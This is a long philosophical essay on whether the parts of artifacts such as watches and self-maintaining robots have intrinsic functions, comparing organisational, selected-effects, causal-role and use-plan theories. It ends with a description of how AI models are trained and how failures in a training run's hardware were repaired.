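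An organ can benefit the farmer and still benefit the cow. Hundreds of litres of blood pass through a cow's udder for every litre of milk, so much of her heart's work supports milk production. The same heartbeats keep her alive, and her body maintains the heart. The heart therefore has an intrinsic function and also contributes to an extrinsic one. The udder is a more mixed case. It has a function across generations, which is to feed calves, but a modern dairy cow gives far more milk than a calf would drink, and the surplus is for people.

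Wyder and colleagues think that robots will have to maintain themselves because people will come to depend on more of them than engineers can maintain. One of these robots might work in a quarry and make all its own parts from what it digs up. Its digging arm would load the owner's trucks and also supply the robot with material for new parts, including new arms. If the owner's profit prevents the arm from having an intrinsic function, a farmer's profit should also prevent a cow's heart from having one.

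The robot maintains itself only because its owner wants it to, whereas the cow's ancestors maintained themselves long before anyone kept cattle. But this is a difference in origin, and the designed bacterium suggests that origin doesn't matter. Another possible difference is that things can go well or badly for a cow, because she can suffer, and perhaps not for a robot. But McLaughlin and the organisational theorists don't think that something needs feelings to have functions or a good of its own. If it did, trees would presumably have neither.

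McLaughlin holds that anything that continually rebuilds itself has a good, whether or not it is alive, so the quarry robot has one. Holt objects that this account fails to confine purposes and norms to biology, and that it rests on the value judgement that persistence is the only good of biological systems. The first objection will trouble only those who are already sure that no machine could have purposes of its own. The second is more serious, because a defender of the account has to explain why the robot's good is to continue existing rather than, say, to dig as much stone as possible.

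The robot's parts can also differ in which conditions they meet. Suppose the owner has the robot make and carry a device that destroys the robot if it is stolen. The device meets C2 because the robot makes it, but fails C1 because it does nothing to maintain the robot. Its only function is to protect the owner's secrets. Similarly, many of an animal's cells have mechanisms for destroying themselves. Holt argues that the organisational account can't explain how these mechanisms have a function, and proposes that a part may also have a function because it benefits other systems of the same type.

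### Which feature each author relies on

Kant's decisive requirement is that the parts produce one another. The watch with the battery-powered arm would not meet it, because the wheels that the arm makes don't produce any parts themselves. Having an external designer also matters for Kant, but mainly to whether a thing is a *natural* purpose.

Mossio and colleagues also rely on production, and they require the part to contribute to the system that produces it. Repair counts only to the extent that it renews parts or helps maintain the system. They set no conditions on who designed the system or who else benefits from it.

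Nicholson's view is harder to determine because he usually lists several features together. His example of a synthetic cell shows that he doesn't think origin matters, and his example of domestic animals shows that something can be useful to others and still be intrinsically purposive. He does think repair matters, but he never considers a machine that repairs itself without producing the parts that do the repairing. He explains intrinsic purposiveness by saying that the parts of an organism produce and maintain each other, so he would probably say that this machine still works only for its user.

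For McLaughlin, the decisive feature is benefit to the system itself. Production matters because it determines which systems can benefit at all. His argument is therefore the most exposed to Holt's objection. If a thing doesn't acquire a good of its own by rebuilding itself, then on McLaughlin's analysis the elephant's heart would have to benefit something else, or it would have no more of a function than the air conditioner's pump.

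## Whether the watch and its repairers form one self-maintaining system

According to P2, something outside an artifact produces and maintains its parts. A watchmaker is outside the watch, but the watch may help keep the watchmaker in business. If it does, it is less clear that the watch's upkeep comes from outside in the sense P2 requires.

Suppose a nurse relies on a mechanical watch to get to work on time. The loop has four steps:

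- The watch helps the nurse arrive on time and so keep her job.
- The nurse's work earns her wages.
- Every few years, some of the wages go to a watchmaker, who lives on what customers pay.
- The watchmaker cleans the watch and replaces its worn wheels.

Many artifacts are part of similar loops. A delivery van brings in money that pays for its servicing, and an AI company's models may bring in some of the money the company spends on running them.

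### Applying the three conditions to the larger system

One candidate system consists of the nurse, the watchmaker and the watch. The watch meets C1 if it helps the nurse earn the money that supports her and the watchmaker. C1 doesn't require a part to be indispensable, so the watch can meet it even though she could use her phone instead. The watch meets C2 because the watchmaker, who is part of this system, makes and renews its wheels. The system easily meets C3 because it makes many distinct structures, including all the organs of two people.

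The wheels seem to meet the conditions too. They turn the hands, which helps the nurse arrive on time, and the watchmaker replaces them. But they met none of the conditions when the system was the watch alone.

One might object that the nurse gives the watchmaker only money, which buys only food and other supplies. Silkworms get food from their keepers without forming a single organism with them, and closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense requires constraints to help produce one another. But the same objection would exclude a lion's legs from closure, since they don't build any of its other organs. They carry the lion to its prey, and so shape an early step in a long process that ends in new tissue. Montévil and Mossio allow for this kind of indirect dependence. The watch also shapes an early step in a long process, which ends with food for the nurse and the watchmaker.

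The loop can also be much tighter. Suppose a toolmaker uses a watch to time how long steel cutters stay in a furnace, and a watchmaker uses those cutters to make new wheels for the same watch. The watch constrains the process that hardens the cutters, and the cutters constrain the process that shapes the wheels. The watch and the cutters help to produce each other, as the 3D printer's bracket and gear did, although people have to assist.

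### Texts that invite the wider reading

Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, suggests that the organisational account might cover both living things and artifacts, because both keep their integrity over time. Following Ulrich Krohs and Peter Kroes, he says that organisms and cultural practices repair themselves from within, whereas artifacts need people to repair them from outside. He thinks that in all three, the parts and the whole help regenerate each other.

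It is hard to treat the people as external to the system while treating the involvement as mutual. The wheels contribute to their own replacement only through their effect on the nurse. If that effect counts as their contribution, she and the watchmaker are part of the system that regenerates the watch.

Artiga also quotes McLaughlin, who argues that if cultural practices, social institutions and newly arisen organic traits have functions without being products of natural selection, some other feedback mechanism must reproduce them. Anyone who agrees and thinks that watches have functions has a reason to look for a loop like the nurse's. But McLaughlin doesn't mention artifacts in this passage, and he infers the loop from the function, so his argument can't show that watches have functions.

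Mossio and colleagues provide better support, though they don't discuss watches. They define a part's primary function as its contribution in the most basic regime that produces and maintains it. Its secondary functions are those it has in more complex regimes. A nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but they suggest it may have the secondary function of supporting glasses. The heart's noise may similarly have a function in a regime that includes doctors, and they say this regime includes "socio-technical interactions".

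If a regime that includes opticians can give the nose the function of holding up glasses, the glasses seem to have a function too. They help the wearer find food and avoid cars, and the opticians make and repair them. A doctor's stethoscope would qualify in the same way. Mossio and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Their note distinguishes artifacts by a lack of upkeep, but that doesn't rule out a function for glasses, which do get upkeep.

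Artiga thinks secondary functions are a mistake. On the account he criticizes, every function helps explain why the part is there, so holding up glasses would help explain why noses exist, which he finds absurd. A nose that couldn't hold glasses would also be failing at one of its functions. More generally, he argues that a function explains a part's presence only if the system maintains the part *because of* what the part does, and he thinks only selection can ensure this. A deaf person's body goes on maintaining its ears, and in anyone, the heartbeat does more than hearing to explain why the ears are still there.

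The watch meets Artiga's condition better than the ear does. The nurse maintains it because it tells the time, and if it stopped keeping time and nobody could mend it, she would stop paying for its upkeep. This connection between timekeeping and upkeep comes from her choices, not from natural selection. The loop therefore depends on what she thinks and wants, which is the most obvious difference from the loop that maintains a heart.

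### A parent and its offspring as one system

Organisational theorists have widened a system's boundaries before, to deal with reproduction. Semen is a problem for the three conditions because it fails C1 in the father, whom it doesn't help to maintain, and C2 in the offspring, which didn't produce it. In 2006 the philosopher Craig Delancey proposed two definitions, one for functions within a lifetime and one for functions across generations.

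*Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) argues that a single definition of function is enough. On its account, a parent and its offspring already form a self-maintaining system, so there is no need to show that a species or an ecosystem is one.

Their argument starts from a single animal, which continually replaces its material and changes shape as it grows. If every stage of its life counted as a separate system, no animal would ever maintain itself, because the system that produced the heart would be different from the one the heart helps to maintain. They hold that the stages belong to one system because each passes its organisation on to the next through an unbroken material connection. Reproduction also passes on organisation in this way, since some of the parent's material becomes part of the offspring. They therefore say that whether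 we consider one organism or a parent with its offspring is only a question of "zooming".

The requirement of a material connection is fairly strict, so the system can't easily be widened further to include the watchmaker. The nurse doesn't pass her organisation on to the watchmaker, and neither of them grows out of a watch. Even a series of watches wouldn't qualify, because a watchmaker who copies an old watch passes on its design but none of its brass. Saborido and colleagues therefore show how one system can outlast an individual, but not how several things that exist side by side can form a single system. The argument that the watch and the people form one has to rely on their mutual dependence.

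### Kant's house and its rent

Kant considers a similar loop in section 65. A house is the cause of the rent its owner receives, but the idea of this rent led the owner to build the house. Because the idea came before the house and the rent itself came after, the house and the rent only appear to cause each other. Kant calls this a connection of ideal causes, as opposed to real ones, and says that human art offers many examples.

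The nurse's loop isn't quite like this, because it concerns upkeep. The wages she earned last year actually helped pay for this year's new wheels. Kant's house can acquire a similar loop once it has tenants, since their rent can pay for a new roof.

However, ideas still guide every repair in these loops. The landlord mends the roof because he expects more rent, and the watchmaker cuts a new wheel to fit an idea of the complete watch. For Kant, a thing whose parts exist because of someone's idea of the whole is a product of art, and it remains one even if the income from it keeps paying for its repairs.

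Kant does compare one human arrangement, a newly formed state, to an organism. In a footnote, he approves of calling it an "organisation" because each citizen should be an end as well as a means. But the nurse's watch is a means to her ends, and nothing in the loop requires anyone to treat it as an end.

### Whether a loop through intentions counts as closure

The organisational theorists dropped Kant's idea of the whole and kept only causes, so they can't simply adopt his reason for excluding the watch. C1 to C3 don't provide a reason either, because they don't restrict the kinds of cause a loop may contain.

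Human digestion also depends on intentions. A person's stomach has nothing to digest unless somebody decides to eat, and usually somebody must also decide to shop and cook. If intentions broke the loop of self-maintenance, human stomachs would have no function, but an earthworm's gut would still have one.

Whether anyone reads the watch also seems to matter little. Clockwork could switch off the toolmaker's furnace at the right time without anybody looking at a dial, and the cutters would come out just as hard. It would be strange if the watch acquired a function when the toolmaker stopped looking at it.

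On the organisational account, then, a loop through intentions can count as closure. But the function the watch gets from the loop isn't quite the ordinary function of a watch. Suppose the nurse retires and, because she is fond of the watch, pays the watchmaker out of her pension to keep it going. The watch no longer helps her earn a living, but if it runs slow it is as faulty as ever, because she still wants it to tell the right time. Conversely, a watch might keep her in work by impressing her employer, although nobody made or bought it for that purpose. Things that help keep people going are often also useful for what people want, but these are different grounds for saying that a thing has a function.

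The difference also matters to philosophers who hope to explain intentions in terms of functions. *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions* points out that their explanation would be circular if functions depended on intentions. The nurse's loop doesn't create this problem by itself, because although her intentions help keep the watch in repair, on the organisational account they aren't what makes telling the time its function.

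### What the watch and its wheels would gain

If the nurse, the watchmaker and the watch form one self-maintaining system, the watch has a function within it. The wheels have one too, which is to drive the hands and so help keep the system going. These functions are intrinsic to the larger system because the people who want the watch to work are part of it. But the wheels have no function intrinsic to the watch alone, because the parts of the watch don't produce or renew one another.

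This would make C false, because C says that the parts of artifacts have no intrinsic function at all. A narrower conclusion would survive, that the parts of an ordinary artifact have no functions intrinsic to the artifact itself. Defenders of the argument may not need more than this, since it preserves the contrast with an elephant's heart, which has its function within the elephant whether or not the elephant belongs to some larger system. The narrower conclusion is also safer because it doesn't depend on where the boundaries of human systems lie.

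### The objection that closure is too easy to achieve

A defender of the original C could reply that loops like the nurse's are too common to show anything about function. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, raises a similar objection to the organisational account as a whole. He begins with Christopher Boorse's 1976 example of a laboratory hose that leaks a gas, which knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out isn't its function.

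The leak is a simple case, and organisational theorists can say that it lacks differentiation. Garson's own example is panic disorder. Suppose somebody feels light-headed in a yoga posture, mistakes this for the start of a heart attack and becomes frightened enough to have a panic attack. Afterwards they watch anxiously for odd sensations, so they notice more of them, and they avoid the posture, so they never learn that it is harmless. The vigilance, the false belief and the attacks help to sustain one another, each in a different way. Garson concludes that the disorder is a differentiated, self-maintaining system. But clinicians regard panic attacks as a dysfunction, and don't think that the attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

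Garson accepts that harmful things can have functions. He thinks the parts of tumours do, because cancer cells undergo selection inside the body and can evolve resistance to treatment. He knows of no comparable selection in panic disorder, which merely perpetuates itself.

His objection threatens the inference from the nurse's loop to the claim that her watch has a function, but it doesn't affect P1, which states only a necessary condition. It equally threatens the organisational explanation of why hearts have functions, so organisational theorists can't use it to exclude the watch.

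Requiring differentiation doesn't help much. Artiga imagines a stick and a big leaf that the water cycle keeps in place and that help keep the cycle going. The cycle then has distinct parts, so by the wording of C3 even the drops of water could have functions. He proposes that a part with a function must itself be one of the distinct parts. This excludes the drops but not the stick or the leaf, and it wouldn't exclude a watch, which is clearly distinct from its owner.

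Saborido and colleagues had already replaced C3 with closure, a stricter notion of mutual dependence. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, uses an example from Mossio and Moreno to distinguish closure from a mere cycle. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could collide forever, but their motion wouldn't produce or maintain any balls. Rider thinks that panic disorder is also only a cycle. This is plausible for the nerves and glands involved, which the body maintains whether or not the person panics. It is less clear for the false belief, which might have faded without the avoidance. The nurse's loop easily passes the billiard test, because it results in new wheels.

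Rider also cites Montévil and Mossio's rule that a group of constraints doesn't have closure if it belongs to a larger system that does. Panic disorder belongs to a person, so its parts have functions only if they contribute to the person's closure, and they generally don't. Garson anticipates a simpler version of this reply, which would restrict functions to parts that help an organism survive or reproduce. He says organisational theorists can't accept the restriction because they want a general theory, and Saborido and colleagues are willing to consider functions in ecosystems. Montévil and Mossio's rule avoids his criticism because it doesn't mention organisms.

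Rider's preferred reply is that closure is a theoretical model, not a definition of function. Scientists simplify when they build models, and they judge a model by how well it guides research, so a few odd cases that fit it needn't count against it. In one of Rider's examples, Montévil and the biologist Ana Soto modelled how breast cells organise themselves in a three-dimensional culture. The cells push on their neighbours and alter the surrounding fibres, which affects other cells. Treating these influences as constraints lets researchers add or remove them one at a time and see what each contributes.

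This is a good defence of closure as a tool for biologists, but it doesn't help settle whether the watch has an intrinsic function. Models with and without the watchmaker might both be useful for different purposes, but P1 is a claim about what functions are. If the wheels had a function only relative to the model somebody chose, their function would depend on an outsider's interests after all.

### Where the boundary could lie

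A rule for drawing boundaries should place the heart's function within the animal, and shouldn't depend on what a researcher is studying. At least three rules are candidates.

One option is to choose the largest closed system, as Montévil and Mossio's rule requires. This handles the case of panic disorder but has an odd consequence for the nurse. If she forms a closed system with the watchmaker and the watch, she is no longer a closed system herself, and her heart has its function only within the trio. If a whole ecosystem were closed, the same would be true of every animal in it.

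Another rule is to choose the smallest closed set that contains the part. For a heart, this set would lie inside the body, so hospitals wouldn't matter. For a watch wheel, it would have to include something outside the watch, such as the nurse and the watchmaker. These results seem right, but the rule might again count panic disorder as a small closed set inside a person.

The most promising test compares how strongly the members of a group depend on one another with how strongly they depend on anything else. Rider describes ecologists and philosophers who similarly divide an ecosystem into modules with relatively high internal cohesion. An animal clearly stands out as a unit by this measure, because most of its organs die within hours if the heart stops. Panic disorder doesn't, since its components depend on the rest of the brain far more than on one another. The nurse, her watch and the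 watchmaker don't either, because she could buy a cheap digital watch instead, the watchmaker has other customers, and either person could survive the other's death.

This measure comes in degrees, and some artifacts would score much higher than the watch. The crew on a long space voyage, for example, might depend on a machine for their oxygen and have to make all its spare parts themselves. If the machine failed, they would die within days, and if they died, nobody would replace its parts. The machine would have a function within the ship for much the same reason that lungs have one within an animal, although its pumps and valves would still not help produce one another.

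## Accounts that give artifacts functions without self-maintenance

A machine that supplied a ship's oxygen would have a function partly because the crew would die without it. Most artifacts matter far less to anyone's survival, but a corkscrew is still for pulling corks. Several theories of function explain this without appealing to self-maintenance, either by the corkscrew or by any larger system. If one of them is right, P1 may be false. To refute P1, though, a theory has to give some part an *intrinsic* function, not just a function, outside any system whose parts produce and maintain one another.

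### Zips, amulets and prototypes that jam

Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, lists facts that any theory of artifact function should fit. One is that the first example of a new invention can have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zip was already for joining two pieces of cloth, although nobody had yet copied it.

An artifact can also have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform. The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet for protecting people from the evil eye. There is no evil eye, so no nazar has ever done this. The philosopher Beth Preston calls such functions "phantom functions". Devices that have nothing to do with magic can have them too. In 2013 Ali Razeghi announced that he had built a time machine, and reporters who doubted that it worked didn't question what it was for. An inventor can similarly think that a prototype that jams is for joining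 cloth, even though it doesn't work yet.

Some artifacts, on the other hand, have functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity, and anthropologists may call this its function even if no member of the group has ever thought of it. So the maker's intentions can't account for every function either.

These cases are awkward for the organisational account. The jammed prototype has done nothing to help maintain Sundback or anyone else. It also can't get a function from its type, as a stopped heart does, because no other zip has worked. If wearing a nazar calms people, organisational theorists could say that it has the function of calming them, but not of averting the evil eye. Nahas adds the case of a rock that somebody picks up to hammer in a stake. The rock is for hammering while the job lasts, but hammering doesn't explain why the rock exists, and may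 well shorten its existence. One could say that the hammering explains why the rock is in a hand and not on the ground, but Nahas worries that this stretches the idea of existence too far.

The organisational account therefore doesn't look like the single theory of artifacts and organisms that Mossio and colleagues hoped for. These examples don't refute P1, since the zip, the nazar and the rock seem to have their functions because of what somebody wants from them.

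### Selected effects

In the selected-effects account, a part's "proper function" is what it is supposed to do. According to Neander (1991), a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. For artifacts, copying by people can take the place of reproduction. Watchmakers keep making wheels of a certain pattern because earlier wheels of that pattern drove the hands at the right speed. A new wheel belongs to this line of copies, so its function is to drive the hands. Ticking is not its function, because nobody copied the earlier wheels for their ticking.

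The account is strongest on broken parts. A wheel that has lost a tooth still belongs to its lineage, so it still has its function but fails to perform it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that theories that leave out history handle such cases badly.

It is less clear whether the wheel's function is intrinsic on this account. The function doesn't depend on what anyone wants now, and the wheel would keep it if everybody died tomorrow. But people selected wheels that gave them what they wanted, so the function still comes from makers and users, though from past ones. A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did for earlier animals, and not on any maker or user.

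The best counterexample to P1 may therefore be a natural one. A coronavirus particle has spikes that attach it to a cell. The particle doesn't make or repair anything, and an infected cell produces all the particle's parts. Yet the spikes seem to be for attaching to cells, regardless of what anyone wants. The selected-effects account explains this easily, because earlier spikes got earlier viruses into cells, where the viruses multiplied. A defender of P1 could reply that the spikes belong to a wider self-maintaining system, made up of generations of viruses and the cells they infect. That may be right, but it is a little odd to count a cell as part of the system the spikes help to maintain when the infection often kills the cell.

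The first zip is harder for the account to explain than the broken wheel, because it had no predecessors. Millikan answers that some things have "derived proper functions", which come from the functions of whatever produced them. People presumably evolved the ability to form plans because plans tend to get carried out. Sundback's plan was for a fastener, so the zip he made to carry it out was for fastening, even if it jammed. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that critics who think the theory can't cover new things have overlooked this part of it.

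The nazar can get its function in the same way, from the plans of people who want protection. It might also have the function of reassuring its wearers, if people keep copying it because it has that effect.

This answer works only by reintroducing the inventor's intentions, as someone who thinks artifacts have borrowed functions would expect. Millikan would say that the intention has a biological function of its own, and that there is no interesting distinction between biological and intentional purposes. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes this, arguing that even if intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them have proper functions, it doesn't follow that those functions are the only reason intentions are purposeful.

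*Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that selection doesn't pick out proper functions correctly and that fitness has no cultural counterpart. It recommends looking at how people reproduce and use things instead. Artiga's theory partly takes this approach. Its central cases of artifact function meet two conditions. People have kept making things of that type partly because of a certain effect, and someone designs, makes or uses the thing for that effect. A watch wheel meets both conditions. The first zip meets only the second, and the totem pole's effect on group identity meets only the first, so these are less central cases.

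### Causal roles

For Cummins, the wheel's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the watch that we want to explain. Its function is to drive the hands if we want to explain how the watch shows the time, but to help produce the ticking if we want to explain how the watch makes a noise.

A function of this kind is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic. An engineer could work it out for a machine of unknown origin, so it doesn't come from the watchmaker's wishes. It also doesn't depend on the wheel's doing anything *for* the watch. The theory makes no claim about what a part is supposed to do, so it mostly addresses a different question from P1 rather than competing with it. Millikan has complained that other philosophers keep setting her against Cummins, although his notion of function is different from proper function and equally legitimate.

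On the original theory, a wheel that can't drive the hands lacks the function of driving them. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe a recent revision by Brandon Conley, on which a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A wheel with a missing tooth is then defective compared with the wheels in other watches of the same model. The revision doesn't help with a jammed first prototype or a nazar, because nothing similar has ever played the role.

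### Plans for using things

In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start with the people who use an artifact. They argue that designing an artifact also involves designing a "use plan", a series of actions by which somebody can use it to reach a goal. For a mechanical watch, the plan might be to wind it, set it, wear it and look at the dial. Roughly, a capacity of the watch is its function if the designers chose the watch for that capacity and passed on the plan, and if people have good reason to believe that the plan works because of that capacity. The function of a wheel in the watch is what it contributes to making the watch suitable for the plan.

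This theory easily accounts for the first zip's function, because Sundback could have had a plan for it before anyone used it. It also explains what is wrong with a broken wheel, since the owner had good reason to expect it to drive the hands. The nazar is more difficult because its wearers have a plan, which they may have learned from people they trust, but the evidence doesn't support it. Houkes and Vermaas require good reasons so that wishful thinking can't create functions, and a phantom function can look much like wishful thinking.

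On this theory, all the functions are extrinsic because they depend on what designers and users are trying to do. Someone could accept the theory for artifacts and P1 for organisms without contradiction.

### Contributions to an agent's goals

Nahas proposes one theory for both. A thing has a function when an agent's goal explains the part it plays in what the agent is doing. Nahas compares two soldiers who survive being shot at. One is wearing a helmet that stops the bullet, and the other is carrying a Bible that happens to stop it. The goal of staying alive explains why the first soldier is wearing a helmet, so the helmet is for stopping bullets. That goal doesn't explain why the second soldier is carrying a Bible, so the Bible has no such function, however useful it was.

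Dong and Piccinini also tie functions to goals, but they exclude accidents by requiring a type of part to make its contribution regularly. In their example, somebody with a headache goes out to buy painkillers and so escapes a bomb at the office, but avoiding bombs still isn't a function of headaches. The two approaches could differ on a rock that somebody uses as a hammer only once.

Nahas holds that a function is always relative to somebody's goal. A watch wheel has the function of driving the hands relative to the owner's goal of knowing the time. If a jeweller makes it into an earring, it has the function of decoration relative to the wearer's goal, and neither function is more genuine than the other. The goal also sets the standard for judging how well the object performs. A good helmet is one that stops bullets, and a wheel with missing teeth is bad at driving hands but may make a good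 earring.

This flexibility makes some cases hard to settle. Nahas admits that a function may end when the activity does, and that it can be hard to say when an activity has ended. A watch in a drawer is still for telling the time, presumably because somebody might use it for that. The nazar has a function on this account if it is enough that the goal of protection explains why people wear it. But Nahas also says that the rock is for hammering insofar as it is actually useful for hammering, and the nazar never actually protects anyone.

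Artifact functions are extrinsic on this theory. A heart's function can be intrinsic because the heart contributes to the goals of the animal it belongs to. This is because the animal is an agent pursuing its own way of life, not because its parts produce one another. P1 would therefore be false if an agent could pursue its own goals without producing its parts. Nahas doesn't offer an example of such an agent, and the agents in the theory are organisms, which do produce their parts.

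### Whether history says anything about the present

Mossio and colleagues object to the selected-effects account mainly because it makes functions "epiphenomenal", meaning that we learn nothing about what a part contributes to the system now from what it was selected for. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, reports the related objection that evolutionary history isn't a cause at work in an organism's present organisation.

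The pair of identical bacteria, one natural and one designed, already suggested this complaint. A more extreme case is an animal that forms by chance and is exactly like a donkey. It has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account its heart has no function.

Defenders of the selected-effects account can reply that they deliberately separate function from present performance. A stopped heart contributes nothing now, but its function is still to pump. Neander argues that biology needs a notion of function that sets a standard for how a part should perform, and that such a notion must refer to history. A part's history is also usually evidence of what it does now, since most hearts descended from good pumps do pump. Biologists who want to know only what a part is doing now can use Cummins's notion.

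This is a fairly good reply, especially as the 2009 account also has to judge a stopped heart by other hearts. Barandiaran suggests a standard that relies on neither history nor comparison with other animals. An animal's other organs need blood at a certain rate, so its heart falls short if it pumps too slowly. If this works, organisational theorists can base the standard on the animal's present needs.

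Artiga and Manolo Martínez raised a more damaging objection in 2016: the organisational account is itself historical. They were responding to the idea that a parent and its offspring form one self-maintaining system, and that a donkey's semen gets its function from this larger system. They argued that the system produces semen only because earlier semen helped earlier donkeys to reproduce, which is the kind of fact that the selected-effects account relies on. Since hearts also help donkeys to have offspring, the same argument should apply to hearts.

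They added that no particular quantity of semen helps to maintain *itself*. Finding a loop would require counting all the semen in a line of donkeys as one scattered thing, an idea they called outlandish.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, agree that their account explains why parts are there, but deny that it is backward-looking. Their denial depends on how they describe closure. In a mammal, the heart helps to maintain the lungs, which later help to maintain the heart. Strictly speaking, this is a chain of events, since nothing goes back in time. It becomes a circle only when a biologist ignores the dates and treats the earlier and later hearts as the same. In that description, what a part contributes comes neither before nor after what maintains the part.

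They say that a part can therefore have a function without having done its job for any length of time. It could even have a function that it performs only once in the history of life. They accept that scattered instances of semen from different generations count as the same functional trait, and say that they identify a heart over time by the same rule.

The reply shows that the account doesn't have to refer to the past, since a present or future contribution can complete the circle. It is more convincing for the heart than for the semen, because nobody doubts that a donkey has the same heart today as it had yesterday. But even if the dates don't matter, whether this donkey's semen has a function still depends on what happens in other donkeys at other times. For reproduction, the two accounts are therefore closer than the 2009 paper suggested.

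### Whether a watch has a good of its own

If selection gives organisms ends, it might give them to watches as well. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, describes it as "a central dogma of environmental ethics" that organisms, unlike artifacts, have interests that deserve moral consideration. Basl and Ronald Sandler have argued that the selected-effects account doesn't support this contrast. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, sets out their reasoning and criticises it. For organisms, it goes roughly as follows:

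1. An organism's parts are there because selection favoured what they did.
2. Anything whose parts have a history like this is directed at ends.
3. Anything directed at ends has a good of its own, since reaching those ends is good for it.

But people also select the parts of a watch for what they do. If steps 2 and 3 are right, the watch has a good of its own too, and rust is bad for the watch as well as for its owner.

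Basl and Sandler reject the objection that a watch has no ends of its own because its ends come from us. If "come from us" means that people made the watch to use it, the same is true of a sheep bred for its wool, and breaking the sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep. If it means that explaining the watch's ends requires mentioning other people's intentions, the same can be true of a person whose parents influenced what she wants from life, and her goals are still hers. Basl accepts that artifacts have interests but thinks these interests carry no moral weight. The last woman on Earth, for instance, would do nothing wrong by destroying her machines. Moosavi points out that this would be equally true if machines had no interests at all.

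Moosavi's own objection begins with step 2. Some clay crystals make rough copies of themselves and arguably undergo natural selection, but few people would say they have ends. Step 3 also needs more support, because the thing that has the end needn't be the thing that benefits. Eyes, for example, are for seeing, but their owner benefits from sight.

Moosavi then gives the reply about borrowed ends a better form. Nothing a watch does would count as its function without some connection to human ends, and this matters more to the argument than the fact that people made the watch. A car moves people, makes noise and pollutes the air, and moving people is its function because that is what people want from it. A lion would be just as goal-directed without people. A woolly sheep has one end that depends on people, producing wool, and many others that don't.

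This is the most promising reply, though Basl and Sandler have an answer to part of it. On the selected-effects account, moving people is the car's function because of the history of copying, so the function would outlast the people. Moosavi also relies on the controversial premise that a function always presupposes a beneficiary. She admits that her argument fails without it, but she thinks the organisational account needs a similar premise to get from self-maintenance to an organism's good.

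A critic who rejects that premise could still resist the conclusion about watches, but would need another way to distinguish them from sheep. Reproduction isn't quite enough, because successful watches also leave more copies. The critic could add that sheep make their own offspring and parts, whereas people make watches, but that is close to the idea behind P1. So even someone who thinks that selection explains functions may want to use the organisational account to decide which selected things have ends of their own.

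### Borrowed standards

All of these theories allow that an ordinary watch wheel has a real function, and all except Cummins's original account allow that a wheel with a missing tooth is defective.

The wheel and the heart still differ on these accounts. If people had only ever bought clocks because the ticking soothes puppies, and had never looked at the dial, the wheels might have had the same shape and motion, but their function would have been to tick. This follows whether functions come from past copying, use plans or the owner's goals. No such change in what people wanted would have given the hearts of wild animals the function of thudding.

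One can therefore give up P1 and still hold that the wheel's function is borrowed and the heart's isn't. But without P1, one can't infer that *all* an artifact's functions are borrowed just because it doesn't renew its parts. One has to ask what makes each function the function it is. This is easy for the watch wheel but harder for a circuit that a computer program has evolved by varying designs at random and keeping those that score best, a process that some people compare to the training of AI systems. The engineers chose how to score the designs, but they may not know what a given component is for until they take the circuit apart.

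## How trained AI systems are produced and kept running

Like engineers who evolve a circuit, people who train an AI model don't design its working parts. Whether those parts have functions of their own depends partly on what the model consists of, what produces each part and what keeps the model running.

### What people make and what they maintain

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The program turns a passage of text into numbers and combines these with the weights to calculate how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next.

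The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, another program takes passages from a huge collection of text and compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow. It then changes the weights slightly to make the right words more likely. In a later stage, people often compare pairs of answers, and the program changes the weights to favour the kind of answer they prefer.

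Training leaves the company with a file of weights. To use the model, staff load this file onto chips, which calculate answers without changing the weights. The chips need electricity, cooling, storage and a network, and all of this needs software and people to maintain it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* describes the result as nested layers, in which the hardware is the material for the computing infrastructure, the infrastructure is the material for the trained model, and the model is the material for a service that people use. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict.

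The layers also need different kinds of upkeep, because chips break, while weights don't wear out but can become outdated. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) treats the need for retraining as part of what an AI system is. On this view, a retrained system is still the same one if it does the same job and remains trustworthy to a compatible degree. Whether the system survives retraining therefore depends on what people require of it, which isn't true of a tree that grows new leaves.

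### A record of failures and repairs

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records this upkeep in detail. Lablup's software managed the machines on which another company, Upstage, trained the 102-billion-weight language model Solar Open in late 2025. The machines were 63 servers with eight chips each. Training used 60 servers at a time, all working in step, so a fault in one could stop the rest.

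During most of the run, the software saved a checkpoint about every two hours. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the other numbers that training needs to continue. After a stoppage, the servers took about half an hour to load the latest checkpoint, then resumed training. On average, they lost about an hour of training per stoppage.

Lablup counts 21 times that training resumed after stopping. Software restarted the job automatically four times, and the median interruption was 1.9 hours. A person restarted it the other 17 times, and the median interruption was 3.3 hours and the longest 53 hours, because some failures happened at night or at weekends.

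The software could restart the training job automatically, but a restart couldn't repair a lasting hardware fault. One of the automatic restarts followed a memory error that hadn't disabled the chip, so nobody had to touch the hardware. The software made 12 series of attempts to restart the job, and only four got training going again. In one of the others, the restart failed 30 times in a row.

People did the repairs. They replaced a chip that its server could no longer detect, and they kept slow servers out of the run by giving them small, separate jobs. After one replacement, nobody renewed the chips' software licences, and the automatic restarts failed for hours because fewer than 60 servers were available.

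The share of failures that a restart resolves varies widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73 per cent in a study of 256 chips.

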